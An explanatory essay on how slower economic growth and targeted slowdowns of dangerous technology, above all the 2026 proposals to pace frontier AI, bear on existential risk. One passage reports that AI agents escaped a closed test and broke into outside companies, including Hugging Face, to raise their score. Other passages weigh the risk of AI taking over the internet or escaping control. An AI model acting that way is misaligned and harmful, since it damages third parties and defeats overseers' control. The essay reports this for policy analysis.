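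Friedman admits that there are exceptions. The Depression made American society more open, and he suggests this may have been because so many people were suffering that they felt they were all in it together. But if the same slump strengthened democracy in one country and destroyed it in another, something else must have made the difference. China is another difficult case. In 2006, Friedman expected it to become significantly more liberal and democratic within his listeners' lifetimes if it kept growing. Chinese incomes have more than doubled since then, but in 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms.

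### Tests of the political argument

Statistical evidence that growth makes countries more democratic is mixed. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues confirmed that richer countries are more democratic, but found that countries whose incomes rose faster did not move further towards democracy. They suggested that events in the distant past had made some countries both rich and democratic.

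Growth may do more to prevent civil war. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti, in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Because war also damages economies, they used changes in rainfall to isolate changes in growth that war had not caused. They found that a drop of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by about half. Antonio Ciccone later disputed the result and argued that newer data show no link between rainfall and conflict. Even if the result holds, a ruined harvest in a poor country is very different from a rich economy growing by 1% a year instead of 2%.

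In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch examined more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies over about 140 years. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by an average of 30%, for example from 10% to 13%. Ordinary recessions had no similar effect. If that is right, a sudden crash is more dangerous politically than a modest slowdown, though the study did not test decades of slow growth.

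Friedman's mechanism has some support from a survey of 20,400 US residents. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked people how strongly they believe that when one group gains, others lose. Those who believed this more strongly tended to want tighter limits on immigration. Younger Americans believe it more than older ones. The researchers attribute this to differences in economic growth during childhood, according to the American Economic Association (2026).

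In the survey, people with a more zero-sum outlook were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, whereas Friedman expects stagnation to weaken support for both. Slow growth may therefore make people quarrel more over shares of income without making them less generous.

Causation could also run from attitudes to growth. A World Economic Forum article (2015) cites an estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in trust raises a country's growth by a fifth of the average rate. Friedman accepts that democracy and tolerance may help economies grow. If much of the historical pattern arose this way, slowing growth would do less political damage than the pattern suggests.

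Even if Friedman is right, the total growth rate may matter less than who benefits, because he defines growth as a rising standard of living for a clear majority of citizens. American GDP grew by an average of 2.6% a year from 2000 to 2004, yet the median income failed to keep pace with inflation. An economy that grew by 1% a year and shared the gains evenly would have done better by his standard. A government that wanted slower GDP growth could therefore offset some of the political harm by spreading the gains more widely.

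Intolerance could lead to existential catastrophe if angry electorates refused to cooperate with other countries or gambled on dangerous technologies to restore growth. But after decades of disappointing growth, voters might also trust inventors' promises less and regulate inventors more. None of these studies measures how slow growth affects the risk of a catastrophe that would end civilisation.

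### Countries too weak to protect themselves

Cowen thinks national defence is the easiest way to see why growth and stability usually go together. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that someone will conquer a society that stays poor, and that the conquerors will probably be nasty. Many past societies collapsed because they had grown too little to cope with drought or fight off an enemy. Cowen expects that if the United States stopped growing now, many free countries would collapse, fall to an enemy or lose their freedom.

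He also worries about public debt. A government that owes one year's GDP and pays 3% interest needs a surplus of about 1% of GDP before interest to stop its debt from outgrowing an economy that grows by 2% a year. At 1% growth, it needs a surplus of about 2%. That money could otherwise pay for defence or for science, such as research into deflecting asteroids. But interest rates often fall when growth does, which would reduce the extra cost.

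Wiblin agreed that it would be very bad if the United States stopped growing, mainly because of the cultural and political effects. But he thought this was a reason to have enough growth to keep people hopeful and able to accept setbacks, and that going from 4% growth to 8% would not necessarily make a country more stable. Cowen replied that the United States was growing by only 2.7% in a strong recovery and was nowhere near growing too fast. His reply is about the United States in 2018 and doesn't refute Wiblin's general point. If faster growth stops adding security above some rate, security can't be a reason to maximise growth.

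Growth also makes dangerous governments stronger. Wiblin asked whether people in the 1930s and 1940s should have welcomed the Soviet Union's rapid growth under Stalin. Cowen said it should have worried them but was plainly good on balance, because the Soviets stopped the Nazis. Wiblin answered that once the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, he might have wished it had grown more slowly. No one in 1949 could have known that the nuclear standoff would end peacefully.

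Security against other countries depends on relative strength. If two countries start out equal, but one grows by 1% a year while the other grows by 2% and spends 3% of its GDP on its armed forces, the slower country would have to spend 4.9% of its GDP to match that spending after 50 years, and 8% after a century. If both countries slowed down equally, neither would need to spend more. The threat of conquest is therefore an argument against one country slowing down on its own. But a country can be too poor to deal with drought or debt whatever its rivals do.

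In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, a response to critics of his book *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen (2019) says the best way to get both growth and stability is to improve institutions, for example by making governments more capable. He thinks such improvements cover most of the choices people face. He admits that growth and safety will sometimes conflict, and says his book offers no solution for those cases. But he puts special weight on avoiding extinction, and would refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything in the galaxy and a 49% chance of losing it all.

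### When only the cautious slow down

The countries most worried about catastrophe are likely to be the most willing to slow down. If only they do so, less careful countries will do a growing share of the world's research. Cowen raised a similar problem when Wiblin asked him about regulating the genetic engineering of children. He expected parents to travel to countries that allowed it, and rules everywhere to loosen towards the weakest standard.

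A general slowdown in the cautious countries could widen the gap between dangerous technology and protection. If these countries did half of the world's dangerous research and 80% of its safety research, and then cut all their research by half, dangerous research worldwide would fall by 25% but safety research would fall by 40%. There would then be a fifth less safety research for the same amount of dangerous research. The next dangerous invention would arrive later, but the world would have done less to prepare for it.

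The cautious countries would also lose influence. If they started with half the world economy and grew by 1% a year while the rest grew by 2%, their share would fall to 38% after 50 years and 27% after a century. They would have less to offer in negotiations and less power to punish anyone who broke a treaty.

These effects depend on how other countries respond. Some governments race ahead mainly because they fear a rival, and they might slow down if the rival did. Less careful countries may also mostly copy the cautious countries' inventions, in which case a slowdown among the cautious would slow them too. The danger is greatest when the less careful countries can already do frontier research themselves.

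### Holding the world back by force

Some people might accept a permanently simpler life in exchange for survival. In his interview with Wiblin, Cowen imagined being 70% sure that nuclear weapons would end the world unless people adopted a "hobbit society", named after the rural and mostly contented people in Tolkien's novels. Even then, he didn't think anyone would be good at bringing it about. He thought people would have to become brutal totalitarians, and the attempt might make nuclear war more likely.

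He compared civilisation to a car that would skid off a cliff if the driver slammed on the brakes. In his view, the best hope is to make existing weapons safer, for example with more reliable warning systems and nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack. A country with such forces has less reason to launch its missiles at the first sign of danger.

Enforcing a hobbit society would also require technology that its members were supposed to have given up. Somebody would have to find hidden laboratories and workshops all over the world. The cheap monitoring that Bostrom describes relies on advanced electronics, so the enforcers would need better technology than everyone else. Control of the enforcers would also be a permanent temptation to anyone who wanted to rule the world.

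The attempt could easily add more risk than it removed. If imposing the new order carried a 5% chance of a war that ended civilisation, it would add about as much risk as civilisation would face over 50 years at 0.1% a year. A halt would have to make the world much safer, and keep it safer for a long time, to offset that risk.

None of this applies to a government that lets growth fall from 2% to 1.5%. Governments already slow growth through taxes, planning rules and cuts to research budgets without becoming tyrannies, and voters can change those policies. Cowen's reply is strongest against a permanent halt to growth that would have to be imposed on everyone.

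### A stagnation that nobody chose

Growth could also end without anyone deciding to stop it. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), worries that humanity could stagnate for a very long time after inventing the means to destroy itself but before inventing adequate protection. He compares humanity to someone climbing a sheer cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if they stop before reaching the top.

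If a society stagnated after learning to engineer deadly pathogens but before learning to stop them from spreading, it would have no new vaccines or detectors, so it would have to rely on better treaties and inspections.

A falling population is one way this could happen. Charles Jones, in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), studied what happens in standard growth models if the population keeps shrinking. In these models, people discover the ideas that make everyone richer, so fewer people make fewer discoveries. Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children each on average, too few to keep the population stable without immigration. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that researchers increasingly expect world population to peak and begin to decline this century.

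In the simplest version, growth is proportional to population. If growth starts at 2% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, growth falls to about 1.2% after 50 years and 0.7% after a century. Adding up all future growth gives

0.02/0.01 = 2

so technology approaches a ceiling of e², or about 7.4 times its present level, however long people wait. Meanwhile, a population of 8 billion would fall to 1 billion in about 200 years and to 1 million in about 900.

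The ceiling on technology is much lower if ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of technology makes the next 1% improvement eight times as hard, and everything else stays the same, technology never doubles. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, society starts giving up consumption for safety only after technology has risen by about two-thirds. With the lower ceiling, technology would stop advancing soon after society began to make that trade.

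When the population keeps shrinking, slowing research does lasting damage, because people will only ever do a limited amount of it. Under the simplest version's assumptions, the research they have yet to do equals what today's population would do in 100 years. If they stopped for 50 years, they would lose 39% of that research, and technology would eventually reach only 3.4 times its present level instead of 7.4. In the usual case, by contrast, a society that pauses can reach the same levels later.

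Jones's result depends on the population shrinking for centuries, but birth rates could recover much sooner. Machines might also take over enough of the research to make up for having fewer people. The model doesn't give a clear reason to speed up growth in general, since birth rates have usually fallen as countries became richer. But it does suggest that people who want slower growth should ask whether there will still be enough researchers when they want to speed up again.

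### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Slow growth also delays protection against natural disasters, but this is a weak objection to it because the natural risk of extinction appears to be very low. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to set upper limits on that risk, as Ord did in his simpler calculation.

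The genus *Homo*, which includes our species and its closest extinct relatives, is about two million years old. If its chance of natural extinction had been one in 870,000 a year, it would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting this long, so a much higher risk is unlikely. Counting only the 200,000 years for which our own species has certainly existed, the same reasoning gives a limit of one in 87,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors use a limit of one in 14,000 a year to be almost certain. At that rate, our species would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving this long.

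| Upper bound on the natural risk per year | Chance of natural extinction during a 1,000-year delay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 7% |

A long delay is dangerous almost entirely because man-made hazards continue during it. At the lowest bound, a thousand-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced cumulative man-made risk by just over 0.1 percentage points. By comparison, a man-made hazard of 0.1% a year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years.

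Humanity's long survival may be a biased guide to extinction risk, because if humans had died out early, nobody would be here to count the years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias with several models. When extinction is likely, the few species that develop science tend to do so quickly, so they look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of low risk.

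The argument fails only if science was very unlikely to develop in much less than 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before this became widespread in Europe.

Humanity's past survival is weaker evidence of safety from dangers that modern life has made worse. A disease that once stayed in one valley can now cross the world by plane, a solar storm that foragers would hardly have noticed could cut off electricity to millions of people, and a government could mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks* (Baum, 2022) argues that natural disasters may be significantly more dangerous than earlier analyses found. According to a summary of the same title by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, pandemics, objects from space and space weather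 could all pose large risks.

Baum is mainly concerned with global catastrophes, including the collapse of civilisation. Collapse would make a long delay much more dangerous in the strict sense only if survivors often failed to recover. An important uncertainty listed in the summary is how much extinction matters compared with collapse. A slowly growing society could also reduce much of the danger without new inventions, for example by storing food and spare transformers.

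### A mild slowdown and a permanent halt

The table compares growth rates over the next 50 years. The last column assumes that growth then returns to 2% and that society faces a 0.1% hazard in each year of delay.

| Growth for 50 years | How much richer people are than their parents were 30 years earlier | Years behind the 2% path | Added cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 56% | 12 | 0.012 |
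| 1% | 35% | 25 | 0.025 |
| 0% | 0% | 50 | 0.05 |

With growth of 1.5% or even 1%, most people would still be clearly better off than their parents if the gains were widely shared, so Friedman's mechanism would still work, though perhaps less strongly. Countries would face a greater risk of conquest only if their rivals kept growing faster. The added risk is small enough that the benefits of 50 years of useful safety work could plausibly outweigh it.

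At zero growth, the average person is no richer than their parents were, and some people can become richer only if others become poorer. A government can no longer rely on growth to reduce the burden of its debts. If growth is to stop permanently, somebody has to enforce the halt on every country and every later generation. Even then, a catastrophe eventually happens unless the remaining risk of one each year falls towards zero fast enough.

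People can reverse a mild slowdown if it starts to do harm, but they may not recover everything they lost. In Jones's simplest model, with the population shrinking by 1% a year, 50 years of research at half the normal pace would permanently lower the ceiling on technology from 7.4 to 5 times its present level.

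## Can dangerous technologies be slowed while the rest of the economy grows?

Most of the harm people expect from slow growth would come from slowing the whole economy. If governments slowed only the technology for engineering deadlier viruses, incomes could keep rising and no country would have to become poorer than its rivals. Some writers therefore care less about how fast the economy grows than about which technologies are developed first.

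### Changing the order

Bostrom named this approach differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought people probably could not stop a feasible and profitable technology for ever, but might be able to put protection in place first. For example, if tiny self-replicating machines became possible, defences against them should be ready before many countries could build the machines.

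Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). Governments already subsidise wind and solar power to replace coal, and Sandbrink and colleagues want them to treat other dangers the same way. They describe three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from other technologies: safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes.

Biology has examples of safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. A safety technology makes risky work less dangerous, as when a company that makes DNA to order uses software to check whether a customer has ordered part of a smallpox genome. A defensive technology, such as better air filtration, protects people regardless of what virologists do. A substitute provides the same benefit more safely. For example, some vaccines use an engineered virus to carry genetic instructions into the body's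 cells, and the skill of hiding such viruses from the immune system could also help somebody make a weapon. RNA vaccines don't require that skill because they deliver their instructions in tiny droplets of fat.

To see how much the order of development can matter, suppose that in ten years researchers will develop a cheap tool for engineering pathogens, and in 20 years a detection network that makes the tool harmless. In each of the ten years between, the hazard rate is 0.5 percentage points higher.

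| Policy | Years until the tool | Years until the network | Years of danger | Added cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Everything twice as fast | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Everything half as fast | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Network five years sooner | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Tool ten years later | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Getting the network five years sooner does as much good here as doubling the speed of all research, and delaying the tool does even more good. Someone can support either policy without deciding whether growth in general makes the world safer.

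Slowing a dangerous technology works less well when developing the protection against it requires that technology. If the people building the network need the pathogen tool to test their work, delaying the tool by ten years also delays the network by ten years, so the dangerous decade starts later but lasts just as long.

### Choosing what to slow

Slowing only the dangerous technologies requires someone to know in advance which ones they are. If 10 out of 1,000 lines of research were dangerous, and reviewers flagged eight of them along with a tenth of the harmless ones, the reviewers would hold up 99 harmless lines and still miss two dangerous ones.

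Waiting for better evidence can make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, pointed out in 1980 that people can change a technology most easily while it is young, before they know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it. Sandbrink and colleagues think people can sometimes foresee the danger early enough, and that changing the order in which technologies are developed can still help after a harmful one has begun to spread.

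Paying for protection requires less foresight than restricting research, because a network that looks for unfamiliar pathogens can work without anyone predicting which ones will be dangerous. Protection also does less damage than restriction if the prediction behind it is wrong.

Restrictions have to hold across borders too, or the work will move to wherever the rules are weakest. Good substitutes make this easier. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, and people kept buying refrigerators because chemists had found other coolants. It also helps if the technology depends on something scarce. Inspectors can look for uranium centrifuges, and perhaps for the specialised chips that companies use to train AI, but they can hardly keep track of everyone who knows how to grow a virus.

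### What waiting can teach

People may learn about a danger by waiting, even when nobody can foresee it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that would raise productivity in many sectors but might be open to disastrous misuse. As years pass without a disaster, people have reason to become more confident that the technology is safe, but if a disaster happens, some sectors that rely on it may be unable to go back to the old one.

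The best policy in the model is gradual and typically convex, meaning adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. A simplified example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and, if it is, the danger comes to light at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without trouble, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8%, and after 20 years to about 3%.

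A sector should adopt the technology once a year's benefit exceeds the expected loss from depending on it that year. That loss is 10% times the current chance that the technology is dangerous, times the damage. The last column assumes that firms pay for only a quarter of the damage.

| Damage if the sector is using the technology when the danger appears | Best time to adopt | When firms adopt |
|---|---|---|
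| None, because the sector can switch back | At once | At once |
| 30 years' benefits | At once | At once |
| 100 years' benefits | After 8 years | At once |
| 300 years' benefits | After 20 years | After 5 years |

Waiting to adopt a dangerous technology is worthwhile only because some of the damage is irreversible. If every sector could drop the technology without loss, people could start using it immediately and stop if something went wrong. Firms adopt it too early because other people bear most of the damage.

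Acemoglu and Lensman find that rules which treat all sectors alike help but generally aren't enough. In the example, a single starting date eight years from now would needlessly delay one sector by eight years and let another start 12 years too soon. Quartz, reporting on the 2023 version, described the best available policy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

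Surprisingly, the model also implies that people should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Suppose the damage in the third row is a permanent annual loss of four times the yearly benefit, discounted at 4% a year. If the technology improves by 2% a year and both the benefit and the damage grow with it, the damage is worth 200 years' benefits instead of 100. The best wait rises from 8 years to nearly 16.

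In the example, people learn about the danger whether or not a particular sector uses the technology. If they could learn only by using it, they would learn nothing under a complete ban, and small trials would be worth some risk. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for rules that work well however the learning happens. They found that a fixed tax on risky research and a firm cap on experimentation together give the best worst-case result.

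To avoid an existential catastrophe, people also have to learn from something milder. Slower adoption helps only if the danger comes from use. It would keep an AI system out of hospitals, but it would not stop one that caused harm while its developer was still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score. Accordingly, most of the year's proposals to slow AI concern its development.

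### Four proposals to slow AI

The mildest proposal is an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, all employees of companies building the most advanced AI. They believed the companies were close to automating AI research, which might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could slow AI development later. As The Decoder noted, they did not ask for a stop or a pause, so nothing would slow yet.

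Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was one of the signatories. In September he went further, calling for slower improvement in what AI models can do in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would still train models and people would still use them.

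Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 was premature, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, learning comes with time, whereas Amodei thinks it also requires a sufficiently advanced system to study. Bostrom's reasoning was similar in his 2026 paper, where he favoured a pause once the system existed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit independent evaluators. The government could block dangerous models, and companies could build more capable models only if safety kept up. No one could use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models until a wait of 60 to 90 days had passed. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next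 frontier model*, reports that Amodei compared this wait to the control rod in a reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, by at least six weeks. The company reportedly wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). More than 100 employees were reportedly moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

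These measures may gain much less time than Amodei wants. Lifland (2026) estimated their effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

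Lifland's group wants a longer slowdown, and he says the estimates are very uncertain. The estimates also leave out any time that Amodei's other principles would gain, especially the rule that capability must wait for safety. That rule could mean a delay of weeks or years, depending on how strictly regulators applied it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, describes a scenario in which a verifiable deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Researchers use the decade to solve alignment, and governments use it to spread the power that AI brings and to make sure they can still reverse course. The economy grows rapidly in the meantime, with the average person's real wealth rising about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year.

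The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants to stop the most dangerous AI work. Its researchers drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train any one system, track AI chips to check compliance and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI, and the rest of the economy could go on growing. The halt would last until developers could proceed without the risks the treaty is meant to prevent.

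### If rivals carry on

A company or country that slows down alone may simply fall behind its rivals. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report hostile to Amodei's plan, says Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November while Anthropic held back.

Whether such companies can agree to slow down depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose two of them compete for a market worth 100, which they split equally if they move at the same pace, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. If both go slowly, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 95% and each can expect to earn 47.5. If one races, the chance falls to 85%, but the racer wins four-fifths of the market and can expect 68, while the other can expect 17. If both race, the chance is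 75% and each can expect 37.5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both went slowly than if they both raced.

In the second case, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is only 50% if one company races and 40% if both do. A company that races alone can expect 40, which is less than the 47.5 it would get if both went slowly. Neither company then wants to break an agreement as long as it can see the other keeping it. Reliable inspections could therefore be enough, whereas the first case requires penalties as well.

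In June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic made verification a condition of any coordinated slowdown, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. They wanted laboratories to be able to confirm that rivals had slowed, so that nobody could use the agreement to get ahead in secret. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, who could provide some of that assurance between American companies.

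OpenAI wants shared standards for the same reason. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. On 30 November it proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each new threshold. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

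China is a harder problem because Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and a slowdown of a year or two in the United States alone could erase it. He wants to make the lead last by restricting sales of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If such controls halved the speed of Chinese progress, China would need 18 months instead of nine to close a nine-month gap.

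Lifland thinks safety will take many years, far longer than any such lead would last, so the United States needs a deal with China. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume its research, but as slowly as it could without losing. The early pause would use up part of the American lead, which would matter little unless the two countries failed to agree on a treaty.

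The two strategies may interfere with each other, because chip controls look to China like an attempt to hold it back. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan in those terms. President Trump also rejected a slowdown. The two governments have since arranged a hotline for AI incidents, a smaller step that could help them build trust but doesn't slow AI development.

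In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked him to separate the two claims by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, they disagree about diplomacy and inspection; if not, they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose by waiting.

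Some critics distrust the enforcers more than the rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy, and that the largest companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Self-serving rules would be less of a danger if they applied only to the most advanced models, though a newcomer trying to catch up would eventually face them too. The lack of a trustworthy regulator is a harder problem, since strict worldwide enforcement could bring the tyranny that Cowen feared from any attempt to hold progress back by force.

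### The jump after a pause

A pause may also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If companies stop training larger models but still buy chips and find better methods, they can train a far more capable model as soon as the pause is over. Suppose their computing power doubles every year, and better methods also double what they can do with it. After a three-year ban on larger training runs, their effective computing power could be 64 times what it was at the start. If the ban also stopped research into better methods, the factor would be 8, and if it stopped chip production as well, there would be no jump.

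A sudden jump could be worse than the gradual progress it replaced, because testers would lose intermediate models they might have learned from. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, many inventions would arrive at once, which increases the total danger if ζ is above 1.

Anthropic's delay is a small example. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some, but not all, of the lost time. This is why Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, rather than only delaying their largest training runs.

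The MIRI treaty does the most to prevent a jump, because it restricts research as well as training. Governments could also lift limits gradually. In the example, letting effective computing power double every six months, with tests at each step, would spread the 64-fold increase over three years.

Gradual release works only if the agreement ends in an orderly way. If a treaty collapsed during a crisis, several countries might use everything they had stored up at once. hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* lists the failure of the initial treaty among the risks that the AI Futures Project acknowledges. In *AI 2040*, governments guard against a breakdown partly with "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", named after the Cold War nuclear doctrine. This might deter cheating, but a false alarm could do great harm.

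### When growth depends on the technology

Differential development is easiest when the dangerous technology is a small part of the economy. AI may be the main source of future growth, so slowing it would be more like slowing the whole economy. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and make economies grow much faster. He also expects it to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI, which puts it in both Sandbrink's defensive and risk-increasing classes.

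Regulators can partly separate dangerous technologies from the rest of the economy by slowing particular uses. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to work that makes future models more capable, and safety work is exempt. The separation is imperfect because a discovery about how models learn can help people build both stronger and safer models.

The cost of a delay depends greatly on its length. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year for a decade, postponing that decade by two years would leave people up to 14% poorer. They would catch up after 12 years, though some would have died by then of diseases that AI would have cured sooner. Two more years at an annual hazard of 0.1% would add only 0.002 to cumulative risk, so even a modest improvement in AI safety would raise the chance of permanent survival.

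A ten-year delay would do much more harm. By its end, people would have less than half the income they would have had with AI. They would also have been unable to use AI against other dangers, including the shortage of researchers that a shrinking population would cause.

A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a slowdown would make the world worse for no reason while falling fertility and weak productivity went unsolved. Another reader replied that even without an AI takeover, AI could still concentrate power in a few hands or gradually push people out of decision-making. A slowdown might help with those dangers too, but only if governments used the time to share out power instead of keeping it for themselves.

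*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the costs of adjusting to a new technology plausibly rise with the speed of change. For example, workers may lose their jobs faster than they can find others, laws and regulators may fall behind, and political elites could use a temporary surge in power to take control of institutions. If adjustment costs do rise this way, some slowing might sacrifice less growth than it seems, because part of the lost growth would have been spent on dealing with the disruption.

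In *AI 2040*, people give up very little, because AI that stops short of superintelligence still makes the world economy grow faster than it ever has. That result comes from the group's own economic model and depends on governments being able to stop AI at a level where it can do most of the world's work but cannot yet escape their control. Under the MIRI treaty, countries would stop at a much lower level and give up more growth to stay further from the danger.
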